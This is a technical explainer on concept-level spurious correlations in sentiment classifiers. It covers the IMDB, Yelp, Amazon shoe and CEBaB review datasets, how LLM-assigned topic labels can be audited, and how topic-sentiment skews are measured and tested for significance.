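# Concept-level spurious correlations in sentiment classifiers: how sentiment skews by topic in IMDB and Yelp reviews

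## What a concept shortcut is and how a classifier learns it

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding, from a text alone, whether its writer approves or disapproves of something. The text is usually a review of a film, business or product, and the classifier either labels it positive or negative or rates it on a five-point scale. A classifier should label "The best British food in New York", an example from *Predicting the Sentiment Polarity and Rating of Yelp Reviews* (2015), as positive or give it five stars.

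Sentiment classifiers learn from labelled reviews. If most training reviews that mention food are favourable, a classifier may learn to treat any mention of food as a sign of approval, even when the reviewer disliked the meal. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no part in making the label correct. A classifier that relies on such a correlation is taking a shortcut.

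A concept is a topic that a review mentions or is about, such as service, food, story or music, whatever words the reviewer uses for it. A classifier uses a concept shortcut when it treats the presence of a concept as evidence for a sentiment label. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first to study the problem at the concept level, and most later work starts from it.

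Zhou and colleagues built classifiers in two ways, both starting from a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned the general patterns of English from a large body of text. The first, fine-tuning, trains that network further on labelled examples of one task. The network turns each review into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a small final layer, the classification head, turns the embedding into a score for each label. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, and LLaMA2 7B, a 2023 model with seven billion weights. The second, in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt contains a few labelled reviews followed by the one to classify, and the model continues the pattern. They used GPT-3.5 for this, with eight labelled reviews in each prompt. All three models are several generations old by late 2026, so their results are best read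 as a record of how older models behaved.

### The review datasets

The IMDB set, one of four review collections that recur in this work, holds 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In the notes to the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) define a negative review as one with a score of at most 4 out of 10 and a positive review as one with at least 7. They left out reviews with scores in between. They also allowed no more than 30 reviews per film and put different films in the training and test halves, so that a classifier gains little by memorising words specific to one film.

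Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) introduced the Yelp set in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, using reviews that Yelp had released for a research competition. Their two-label version has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews, again split evenly, and counts one- and two-star reviews as negative. Their paper lists three- and four-star reviews as positive, while *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) lists four- and five-star reviews. There is also a version with five labels, one per star rating, but most of the studies discussed here use two labels.

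Amazon shoe reviews and CEBaB have five labels. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built CEBaB from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews, changing one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping the rest. In the paper's toy example, a "rude waiter" becomes a "friendly waiter" and the rating rises from four stars to five. The dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people rated each one overall and marked each aspect as positive, negative or not expressed.

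Zhou and colleagues used part of each dataset and chose three concepts in each. CeBaB's human annotators supplied its concept labels, and a language model supplied them for the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Labels | Training reviews | Test reviews | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | films | 2 | 14,956 | 4,000 | acting, comedy, music |
| Yelp | businesses | 2 | 34,184 | 4,000 | food, price, service |
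| Amazon shoes | shoes | 5 | 70,117 | 8,000 | size, color, style |
| CeBaB | restaurants | 5 | 7,350 | 2,000 | service, food, ambiance |

An even split between positive and negative does not prevent a lopsided split within a topic. Take an invented set of 1,000 reviews, 500 of them positive. Food comes up in 400, and 320 of those are positive. Positive reviews then make up 80% of the reviews with food and 30% of the rest (180 out of 600). That difference of 50 percentage points is the concept skew. A group is all the reviews that share one concept status and one label, so this set has four:

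| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 320 | 80 |
| Does not mention food | 180 | 420 |

The groups of 320 and 420 reviews follow the pattern and together form the majority. The 80 complaints about food and the 180 favourable reviews of other things go against it, so a food shortcut gets them wrong.

### From a director's name to a Thai steak

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a few example reviews. The positive reviews in training praise burgers and salsa, and the negative ones concern an airport and a closed business. A new review then calls a Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming", and the classifier labels it positive. The phrase "Thai steak" never occurred in training, so the classifier must have treated steak as food, like the burgers and salsa.

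The same reviewer in this example also thought the french dip "looked delicious", and the word "delicious" could mislead a classifier that has learned no shortcut. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which a classifier trained on praise for pizza and lasagna labels a complaint about soggy breading and dry meat as positive. Both examples are illustrations, and a single misread review seldom shows why the classifier misread it.

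Earlier research looked mostly at single words. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. "Spielberg" got a positive weight because Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, and the name of the action star Steven Seagal got a more negative weight than "failure". An error analysis in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) shows that a small difference in weights can flip a prediction. The classifier gave "good" a weight of +0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236, and it labeled "Really good movie" negative.

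In the same data, "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. Since both words name the same concept, this shortcut depended on the word rather than the topic. A concept shortcut would treat "film", "movie" and "picture" alike, and would extend to wordings that were absent from the training data. This makes it harder to remove by deleting suspicious words. IMDB's use of different films for training and testing doesn't prevent it either. That separation stops a classifier from benefiting from character names, but topics such as comedy and music appear in both sets.

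The most direct evidence that classifiers generalise a shortcut to new words in the same category comes from *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which added a sentence to each Yelp review saying where the reviewer had written it. In training, five-star reviews always named a country and one-star reviews always named a city, with graded odds for the ratings in between. The test reviews named countries and cities that were absent from the training set. BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, reached 65.0% accuracy on the five-star scale when the test reviews followed the training pattern and 38.1% when the pattern was reversed. When the single word "honestly" was planted instead of the places, accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 63.4% to 36.4%.

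The same researchers also planted a topic. The task was to predict a beer's palate rating from a review. To each review they attached a passage about either aroma or appearance, chosen without regard to what the passage said, and they paired aroma mainly with high palate ratings. When they reversed that pattern, BERT's macro F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over the labels, was 12.8 points lower, while three fine-tuned Llama models lost between 1.0 and 1.9 points. So a pure concept shortcut exists, at least in BERT, and the larger models were much less prone to this one. But the planted patterns were far more regular than anything in an ordinary set of reviews, so we can infer little about natural skews from the size of the drops.

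### Why ordinary training learns the shortcut

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model's weights W to make its average loss small. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write the quantity as

L(W) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W))

where xᵢ is one of N training reviews, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; W) the model's prediction and ℓ the penalty for a bad prediction. The formula has no term for the reason a feature predicts the label. Any feature that lowers the average will do.

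In the invented food set, a classifier that used only whether a review mentions food would get 740 of the 1,000 reviews right. Relying on food lowers the loss on those 740 and raises it on the other 260, and the average loss falls. The 80 complaints about food make up only 8% of the terms in that average, so a model could misclassify all of them and still reach 92% accuracy.

A classifier learns the shortcut partly because it cannot read sentiment perfectly. If it could, it would gain nothing from knowing the topic, but many reviews are mixed, ironic or vague, and on those the topic improves its predictions during training. The other reason has to do with the order in which a network learns things.

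Networks tend to pick up simple features before complicated ones. Fazla and Hashemi show this in an image task, where the background of a bird photograph came to drive the network's scores well before the bird did. They also derive a condition for it. Let α be the share of training examples that follow the spurious pattern, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious feature and of the core feature, the one that really determines the label. The spurious feature leads early training if

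βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

In the food example, α is 0.74, so 2α − 1 is 0.48, and the food signal would have to be a little more than twice as strong as the sentiment signal. While the condition holds, for a period early in training, the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a coin toss, on majority examples and above it on minority examples, which are the reviews that could correct the classifier.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give a stronger result in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a small two-layer network whose correct label depends on two inputs jointly, so neither is informative alone. (Negation in reviews is loosely similar, since "not" reverses whatever follows it.) A third input agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns this third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it confidently classifies the majority of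 examples, where the third input matches the label, those examples produce little further correction, learning slows, and the true signal stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority, where the third input and label disagree, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

That theorem applies only when the minority's share shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. Reviews are closer to the fixed-share case. "Terrible" is also hardly a more complicated feature than "food", especially for a pretrained model. The theory makes it plausible that a classifier learns a concept shortcut alongside sentiment words, but it gives no reason to expect a classifier to ignore those words.

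Further training does not necessarily remove the shortcut either, because a network can memorise individual exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a set of "critical neurons" that strongly affect performance on minority examples during training but barely affect performance on the majority. Memorising 80 complaints about food lowers the training loss without teaching the classifier to handle new ones. Wang and Culotta point out that an ordinary test set will not expose the problem, since a random sample from the same source has the same skew.

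### What the shoe-review embeddings show

For a shortcut to spread from burgers to Thai steak, the model has to represent the two in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues looked for such similarity in the Amazon shoe reviews. They first ranked words by their association with each concept, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) ]

Here p(t) is the share of reviews containing word t, p(c) the share with concept c, and p(t, c) the share with both. The score is high when the word and concept occur together more often than expected by chance. The ten highest-scoring words for size included "small", "sizing" and "9m"; for color, "taupe", "teal" and "champagne"; and for style, "stylish", "vibe" and "frumpy". After dropping entries with special characters, they fed the words to a DistilBERT fine-tuned on the shoe reviews and took the embeddings from its last layer.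 They then grouped the embeddings by cosine distance, which measures how much two embeddings differ in direction, and found four small clusters, each belonging to a single concept.

This suggests how a classifier could learn the shortcut. The classification head computes its scores from embeddings, so if "taupe" and "teal" have nearly the same embedding, what it learns about one will largely carry over to the other. A skew spread thinly over dozens of color words could then act as one strong signal.

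But the clusters do not prove that the model uses the concept. Color words have similar meanings, so a language model would probably group them before being trained on any sentiment labels. The analysis does not compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, or with one trained on balanced data. It also covers fewer than thirty words, presented outside any review. More generally, a network can contain information that does not affect its output, which is why Abraham and colleagues caution that detecting a concept inside a model is not a reliable causal explanation of what the model does. The study's own results support this, since size, color and style all formed clusters but DistilBERT's predictions showed a large bias only for style.

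In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparisons, but only for single words. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards. To measure the shift, they used a model trained on unfiltered data to score the word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. For "movie", the predicted probability of a positive label changed by an average of 67.4 points after training on the filtered reviews, and by 0.09 points after training on unfiltered ones. This links the change in the embedding to the skew in the data,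 which the shoe clusters cannot do.

In that experiment, however, the score for "film" stayed at 0.03 even in the model trained on filtered reviews, although "film" had started out as a close neighbour of "movie". A shortcut evidently does not always spread between words with similar embeddings. This is probably because reviews containing "film" still came with both labels, which gave the model evidence for telling the two words apart. It has no such evidence for "Thai steak", which never occurs in training.

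### Who bears the errors

Errors from a concept shortcut all push in the same direction, so averaging over more reviews does not cancel them out as it would many random errors. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate mentions of service with complaints, as the Yelp training data would encourage, since most of the reviews there that mention service are negative. A restaurant known for its staff gets a lot of praise for service, and the classifier misreads some of it as criticism. A competitor whose customers write mainly about the food is unaffected. Any ranking or suggested rating based on the classifier's output then puts the first restaurant at a disadvantage because its customers wrote about service. This case is hypothetical, but customers and competitors do judge businesses by their reviews, and *Predicting the Sentiment Polarity and Rating of Yelp Reviews* proposes automatic star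 ratings as one application.

The same problem appears in research on fairness. Wang and Culotta describe toxic-comment classifiers that learn to associate the names of ethnic groups with toxicity because those groups are so often the targets of abuse. Such a classifier may then flag harmless comments that merely discuss the group. In both cases, good overall accuracy hides poor accuracy on a particular group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Demographic groups consist of people, often with a legal claim to equal treatment, whereas the groups here are sets of reviews, and errors harm a person or a business only through how someone uses the labels.

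## Labelling the concepts in a set of reviews

Review datasets usually label each text's sentiment but not its topics, so researchers have to decide which reviews contain a concept before they can measure its skew. A program could search for text patterns that express the concept, but Zhou and colleagues and Kocak and colleagues both used a language model. Their two procedures can put the same review in different groups.

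### Two labelling procedures

Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to name the concepts in each text and counted how often each one came up. From the most frequent concepts, they kept the three per dataset that they judged should have no bearing on whether a review is favourable.

GPT-3.5 then went through the reviews again, five at a time. The prompt contained the three concepts, five labelled examples and an instruction to list only the concepts "explicitly mentioned" in each review, or to answer "none". The researchers ran this step twice at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to the model's answers, and kept only the reviews and labels on which both runs agreed.

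Kocak and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the main concept of each review in a single word, such as "acting" or "plot". This produced many different words, so they had GPT-4o group them under a short list of headings and then match each review's word to the closest heading. Because GPT-4o received only the word and the headings for this match, not the review, it could not correct an earlier misreading. It also had no "none" option, so every review got exactly one concept.

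### Mention or main subject

"Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" is a toy review from Abraham and colleagues. It has four stars, so it counts as positive overall. Its concept status depends on the procedure:

| Concept | Labelled by mention | Main subject "food" | Main subject "service" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | present | present | absent |
| Ambiance | present | absent | absent |
| Service | present | absent | present |

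The review counts as an example of all three concepts if every mention is labelled, but of only one if it gets a single label, and the text doesn't determine which. If GPT-4o picks "food", the review is grouped with the positive reviews not labelled "service", even though it mentions a rude waiter.

Labelling reviews by main subject instead of by every concept mentioned can change the size of a skew, or even its direction. If satisfied diners mentioned the service only in passing and dissatisfied ones wrote mostly about it, service would look much more negative with main-subject labels than with mention labels. Both results would be correct, but for different questions. Mention labels are usually better for studying shortcuts, since a classifier's input includes passing remarks too. They work less well for a concept that almost every review mentions, because few reviews without it are left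 for comparison.

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 models asked for several labels pick them one at a time, usually with nearly all the probability on one label, and that the second label tends to be less accurate than the first. The share of answers with several labels also roughly followed the share of such examples in the prompt. Most of their tasks concerned emotions and moral themes. If the same holds for reviews, a prompt whose examples each have one concept would lead the model to overlook the second concept in a mixed review. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each concept might avoid this, but would require more queries.

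### Why "experience" is harder to label than "food"

A reader who says that a review mentions food can point to the words. "Experience" is harder to label consistently, because every restaurant review describes one. Labellers use the term mostly when nothing more specific comes to mind, so two careful people can easily disagree.

In *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed more often on price and service than on "store" and "general". Often they disagreed only about an extra label, such as "general", that one of them had added. *ProxAnn* (2025), a study of how people judge automatically generated topics, similarly found that topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to combine several themes.

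The label "emotion" also partly records sentiment, because a labeller is most likely to notice emotion in a furious or delighted review. A skew for "emotion" might therefore reflect little more than this overlap. The one-word procedure is more likely to produce such vague labels, since the model must always name something and can use a vague label when nothing else fits.

### How good the labels are

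Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-3.5 against CEBaB's human labels for service. Its accuracy was 90.4%, close to the 92.9% they report as the average agreement among five human annotators. This is encouraging, but GPT-3.5 judged whether a review mentioned service, while CEBaB's annotators judged the sentiment towards it. If a reviewer writes only that the waiter brought the bill, GPT-3.5 could correctly report a mention of service and still disagree with the human label. The baseline is also fairly high. In the full dataset, about 68% of the texts with a majority vote on service express a view of it, so a labeller that always answered "yes" would be about 68% accurate.

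The check covers one concrete concept in restaurant reviews. The study used human labels for CEBaB, so the check did not test the GPT-3.5 labels the study relied on, such as those for style in shoe reviews or music in film reviews. A single accuracy figure also does not show whether errors were equally common in positive and negative reviews.

Running the model twice removes some random errors but few consistent ones. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), two runs of the same Llama model had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.80 between Llama and a GPT model, and notably lower between the models and crowdworkers. Those labels concerned empathy, but a model that systematically misreads "style" would also give similar labels on both runs.

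Kocak and colleagues had seven people rate from 1 to 5 how accurately each label reflected its review. The average was 4.31 for Yelp, with 100% of ratings above 3, and 3.81 for IMDB, with 70% above 3. However, the raters saw only ten labels per dataset, and a labeller that was wrong on a quarter of all reviews would still get all ten right about one time in 18. They also judged labels that GPT-4o had already chosen, so a rater could accept "food" as accurate without recording that the review also discussed service.

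More recent comparisons cover other kinds of text and put models near human level on topics, though not always at it:

- *Parliamentary speeches.* In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.59 to 0.68, and with GPT-4o at 0.60 to 0.64.
- *Requests for advice.* *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) reports agreement on seven broad topics as Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Two people reached 0.72 with each other and about 0.61 with the model.
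- *Historical Czech documents.* In *CzechTopic* (2026), GPT-5.2 approached human performance at detecting topics, but the best model remained below human agreement.

*Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) provides the closest evidence on reviews, using ones about restaurants and laptops. The models matched human labels best on sentiment, with F1 scores near 90%, and had more trouble choosing among 12 restaurant categories or 112 laptop categories. A yes-or-no question about food is easier than choosing among that many categories. A newer model would probably label concrete concepts better than GPT-3.5, but vague ones would stay difficult because people also disagree on them.

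### What labelling errors do to a skew

Errors that have nothing to do with sentiment make a skew look smaller. Take the invented set of 1,000 reviews again, with its food skew of 50 points. Suppose a model finds 90% of the food mentions and wrongly marks 10% of the other reviews, whatever their sentiment. It marks 306 positive reviews (288 of the 320 that mention food and 18 of the other 180) and, by the same arithmetic, 114 negative ones. Positive reviews now make up 73% of the marked reviews and 33% of the rest, and the measured skew falls to 39 points. In general,

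measured skew = (a + b − 1) × true skew

where a is the share of marked reviews that really have the concept and b is the share of unmarked reviews that really lack it. Here a is 0.857 and b is 0.931, so about 79% of the skew survives.

Errors that depend on sentiment can be worse, because they can create a skew where none exists. Imagine another 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, in which 200 positive and 200 negative reviews mention service, so there is no skew. Complaints tend to name the waiter, while praise may be vaguer ("everyone made us feel at home"). Suppose the model therefore finds 95% of the mentions in negative reviews and 75% of those in positive ones, with no false marks. It marks 190 negative and 150 positive reviews. Positive reviews make up 44% of the marked set and 53% of the rest, a false skew of about 9 points, even though 94% of the labels are correct.

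Statisticians have long known about this problem, and several recent papers warn about it in work with language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that even a labeller that is 95% accurate can bias a result by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether tweets containing "Trump" more often present content moderation as a problem, and compared the conclusions from model labels with those from human labels. The best models they tested gave the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, mostly by missing real differences. Measuring a concept's skew is the same kind of comparison, except that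 the sentiment is known and the model assigns the reviews to groups. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold of statistical significance, so a skew of 50 points is fairly safe to rely on, but one of 5 points is not. Rewording the prompt made little difference on average, and wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed well on the labels.

### Auditing the labels

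An audit therefore has to measure errors separately in each group. The following procedure does this for one concept.

1. Define the concept in writing. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concludes that guidelines must specify whether implicit expressions count. "We waited forty minutes for a drink" is a complaint about service that never uses the word.
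2. Sort the reviews into four groups by the model's concept label and the sentiment label, and draw perhaps 100 at random from each. If two runs of the model disagreed on some reviews, sample those as well, since dropping them can change the skew. A rare concept needs a larger sample of unmarked reviews, because a small error rate there can involve more reviews than the whole marked group.
3. Have two people label the sample independently, before they see the model's answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order so that the model's answer would not sway the annotators. If time is short, the second person can label a subset, as in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), where one expert labelled 320 texts and another labelled 100 of them.
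4. Report the errors for each group, and give kappa alongside percentage agreement. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of items, yet kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every item belonged to one class. Neither number is enough alone when a concept is very common or very rare.
5. Read the disagreements. Some will be human oversights, which the annotators of *WhoSaidIt* also found. If the model's errors have a pattern, revise the prompt, relabel everything and audit a fresh sample.
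6. Use the error rates to correct the counts in each group, then recalculate the skew.

In the service example, suppose the audit finds no false marks, but 14 of 100 unmarked positive reviews and 3 of 100 unmarked negative ones mention service. There are 350 unmarked positive reviews and 310 unmarked negative ones, so the model missed about 49 positive reviews and 9 negative ones. Adding these to the 150 positive and 190 negative reviews it marked gives about 199 of each, which removes the false skew.

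*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for more elaborate corrections of this kind. Baumann and colleagues found that two such methods brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone often avoided false positives better than using a large set of uncorrected model labels. Where human labels are unavailable, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining at least three imperfect labels for each text.

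The sample size limits how precise any correction can be. With 100 reviews per group, the estimate of 49 missed positive reviews has a margin of error of about 24 either way, so the corrected skew is uncertain by roughly 5 points in each direction. This is precise enough to show that the 9-point skew is false, but not to rule out a real skew of 3 or 4 points.

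## Measuring how sentiment skews within each concept

Once every review has a concept label as well as a sentiment label, measuring a skew is a matter of counting. Take an invented set of 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, in which 2,000 mention service:

| | Positive | Negative | Total | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions service | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Does not mention service | 4,400 | 3,600 | 8,000 | 55% |
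| All reviews | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

The positive share is the percentage of each row's reviews that are positive. It is 30% for reviews that mention service and 55% for those that don't, so the concept skew is −25 points. A classifier that used only whether a review mentions service could predict "negative" for the 2,000 reviews that do and "positive" for the other 8,000, and it would be right 58% of the time.

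The even split in the bottom row does not show this skew, because the overall share is a weighted average of the two rows above it (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 55 = 50). The reviews that mention service are 20 points below an even split, and the other reviews offset this by being 5 points above it. The rarer the concept, the smaller the offset needed. If 200 reviews mentioned parking and all of them were negative, the set would still balance if about 51% of the other 9,800 were positive.

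### Odds ratios and mutual information

The difference in positive shares is easy to read, but it depends on the mix of labels in the dataset. The odds ratio does not. The odds of a positive label are 600 to 1,400 (0.43) when a review mentions service and 4,400 to 3,600 (1.22) when it doesn't, and dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio = (600 × 3,600) / (1,400 × 4,400) ≈ 0.35

An odds ratio of 1 means no skew, and a ratio below 1 means the concept leans negative. An odds ratio of 0.35 for the positive label is the same skew as a ratio of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, for the negative label.

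Suppose the 10,000 reviews came from a website with three times as many positive reviews as negative ones, and someone randomly discarded two thirds of the positive reviews to balance the labels. Before then, 1,800 positive and 1,400 negative reviews mentioned service, while 13,200 positive and 3,600 negative reviews did not. Most reviews that mentioned service were positive (56%, compared with 79% of the others), but the odds ratio was still 0.35. Whether most reviews that mention a concept are positive therefore depends partly on how the dataset was assembled.

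Mutual information measures how much knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the label, on average over all the reviews:

I(C; Y) = Σ P(c, y) log₂ [ P(c, y) / (P(c) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over the four cells of the table. P(c, y) is the share of reviews in a cell, and P(c) and P(y) are the shares for its row and column. The logarithm is the same kind of pointwise score that Zhou and colleagues used to link words to concepts, and here it is weighted by how many reviews the cell contains.

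| Cell | P(c, y) | P(c) P(y) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, positive | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.044 |
| Service, negative | 0.14 | 0.10 | +0.068 |
| No service, positive | 0.44 | 0.40 | +0.061 |
| No service, negative | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.055 |

The mutual information totals about 0.03 bits. An unknown label in a balanced set carries one bit of uncertainty, so the concept removes about 3% of it. This is small for a 25-point skew, partly because four fifths of the reviews do not mention service, and their labels remain almost as uncertain as before. Swapping the positive and negative columns would not change the result, so mutual information can be used to rank concepts by how informative they are, but not to determine whether they skew positive or negative.

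### The score that CURE uses

Kocak and colleagues rank concepts by a version of mutual information that adds up only the cells where the concept is present. For service this gives −0.044 + 0.068, or about 0.024 bits, which leaves out a fifth of the total. Leaving out the other cells makes more sense in their setting than it would here, because each of their reviews has exactly one concept, so a review that is not about service counts towards another concept's score. The scores of all their concepts add up to the full mutual information between concept and label.

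However, the score reflects both how skewed a concept is and how often it occurs. A concept that occurs in 200 of the 10,000 reviews, 180 of them positive, would have a skew of 41 points, far larger than that of service, but a score of only 0.011 bits. Kocak and colleagues used the concepts with the highest scores for their biased training set and those with the lowest for their out-of-distribution test. A low score can result from either balanced labels or rarity, so it helps to check the positive shares as well.

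Their formal definition of a biased dataset has a different problem, which is that it doesn't account for the labels within each concept. It requires only equal numbers of each sentiment label and at least two concepts that occur in different numbers of documents. A set with 300 reviews about acting and 200 about plot would therefore count as biased even if half the reviews in each group were positive. The definition would exclude a set with 250 of each in which every review about acting was positive and every review about plot was negative. Their description of the experiment does use the relevant sense of bias, in which some concepts are over-represented under one label.

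This mistake is easy to make because "imbalanced data" usually refers to unequal numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case as one where some class or group has too few examples, such as fraudulent payments among legitimate ones. Two common remedies are to add examples of the rare class or remove examples of the common one. Neither would change the service example, which already has 5,000 reviews with each label.

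### Published skews

Zhou and colleagues plotted the labels of the reviews that mention each of their twelve concepts. For the five-label datasets, they counted the top two ratings as positive and the other three as negative. Positive labels outnumber negative ones for ten of the twelve concepts.

| Dataset | Mostly positive | Mostly negative | Markedly uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | acting, comedy, music | none | music |
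| Yelp | food, price | service | food |
| Amazon shoes | color, style | size | style |
| CEBaB | service, food, ambiance | none | none |

They describe the labels as balanced for most concepts, but less so for music, food and style. A heading in one of their later tables describes Yelp's service reviews as mostly positive. That is probably a mistake, since their text and main results table both describe them as mostly negative.

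The plot shows only the reviews that have a concept, without the rest for comparison. This matters little if the whole sample is evenly split between positive and negative reviews, as the full IMDB and Yelp sets are. It could matter a good deal for the shoe reviews, because Amazon customers tend to give high ratings. Stanford's *CS 224U / LING 188/288* (2014), a set of course problems, lists 39,383 one-star and 148,260 four-star reviews in a collection of English-language Amazon reviews. If most shoe reviews are positive, a mostly positive set of reviews about color may have no skew. Some of the ten positive leanings may therefore reflect the overall mix of labels. Size is harder to explain this way because it leans negative.

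Reviews about service lean negative in Yelp and positive in CEBaB, so the same topic can skew in different directions in different datasets. The difference may be because Yelp covers all kinds of businesses and CEBaB only restaurants, or because many of CEBaB's texts are reviews that crowdworkers rewrote.

In an appendix on their imbalanced groups, Kocak and colleagues show the sentiment distributions of four more concepts: emotion, story, experience and service. The first two are presumably from IMDB and the other two from Yelp. The distributions appear as bar charts without a table of counts, so it is clearer that these concepts are skewed than by exactly how much. The only direction they state in words is for another concept, humor, which they say is mostly positive in IMDB, as Zhou and colleagues found for comedy. Their "service" contains only reviews with service as the main subject,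 so it may not lean the same way as Zhou and colleagues' "service".

More exact figures exist for groups of words. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose patterns that might be associated with a label, each written as a short true-or-false code test. On IMDB, the pattern "contains *superb*, *excellent* or *wonderful*" had an odds ratio of 5.26 towards the positive label, and "contains *stupid*, *crap*, *sucks* or *terrible*" had one of 6.67 towards the negative label. Strong associations are expected here because these words express sentiment. The invented service skew, at 2.9 towards negative, is weaker than that of the insulting words, but not enormously so.

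### Telling a skew from chance

A concept that appears in only a few reviews can look skewed by chance. If ten reviews mention parking and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, there is about an 11% chance that at least eight share a label. Among 100 such concepts, an average of about 11 would show a split of 80 to 20 or worse, even though none has a real skew.

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate could vary by chance. In the service example, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.39, and the skew of −25 points has a margin of error of about 2 points. Dividing every cell by 100 leaves 6 positive and 14 negative reviews that mention service, and 44 positive and 36 negative ones that do not. The shares and the odds ratio stay the same, but the interval for the odds ratio now runs from 0.12 to just over 1, so the data are compatible with a very large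 skew or with none.

Fisher's exact test keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates the probability that randomly assigning labels to reviews would produce a table at least as lopsided as the real one. It needs no large-sample approximation, so it suits tables with small counts. The probability is about 8% for the table of 100 reviews, above the usual 5% threshold, and practically zero for the full table.

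Testing many concepts calls for a stricter threshold, because at 5% a researcher who tests 100 unskewed concepts should expect about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Competency Problems* (2021) uses it in a study of single words, which plots the number of times each word occurs against the share of a label among the texts that contain it. A curve on the plot marks the share above which an association is detectable. The same idea works for concepts. With twelve concepts in a balanced set, a rough calculation puts the threshold for a positive lean at these values:

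| Reviews with the concept | Positive share needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 53% |

The Bonferroni correction is strict and can miss real skews when there are many concepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, and limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the first k as significant. With twelve concepts, the threshold is 0.0042 for the smallest p-value, 0.0083 for the next, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

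Ravuru and Srivastava combine these tools on a balanced sample of 5,000 texts, which they split into two parts with the same label proportions. In the first part, they apply Fisher's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to every pair of pattern and label, and also require a minimum odds ratio and a minimum number of matching texts. Patterns that pass must pass again in the second part. This second test removes many chance findings and gives a fairer estimate of effect size, because patterns selected for extreme results in one sample usually look less extreme in another. Their patterns cannot express a topic such as food, because no short rule recognises every way of mentioning it, but a language model's concept labels can replace the patterns without changing the rest of the procedure.

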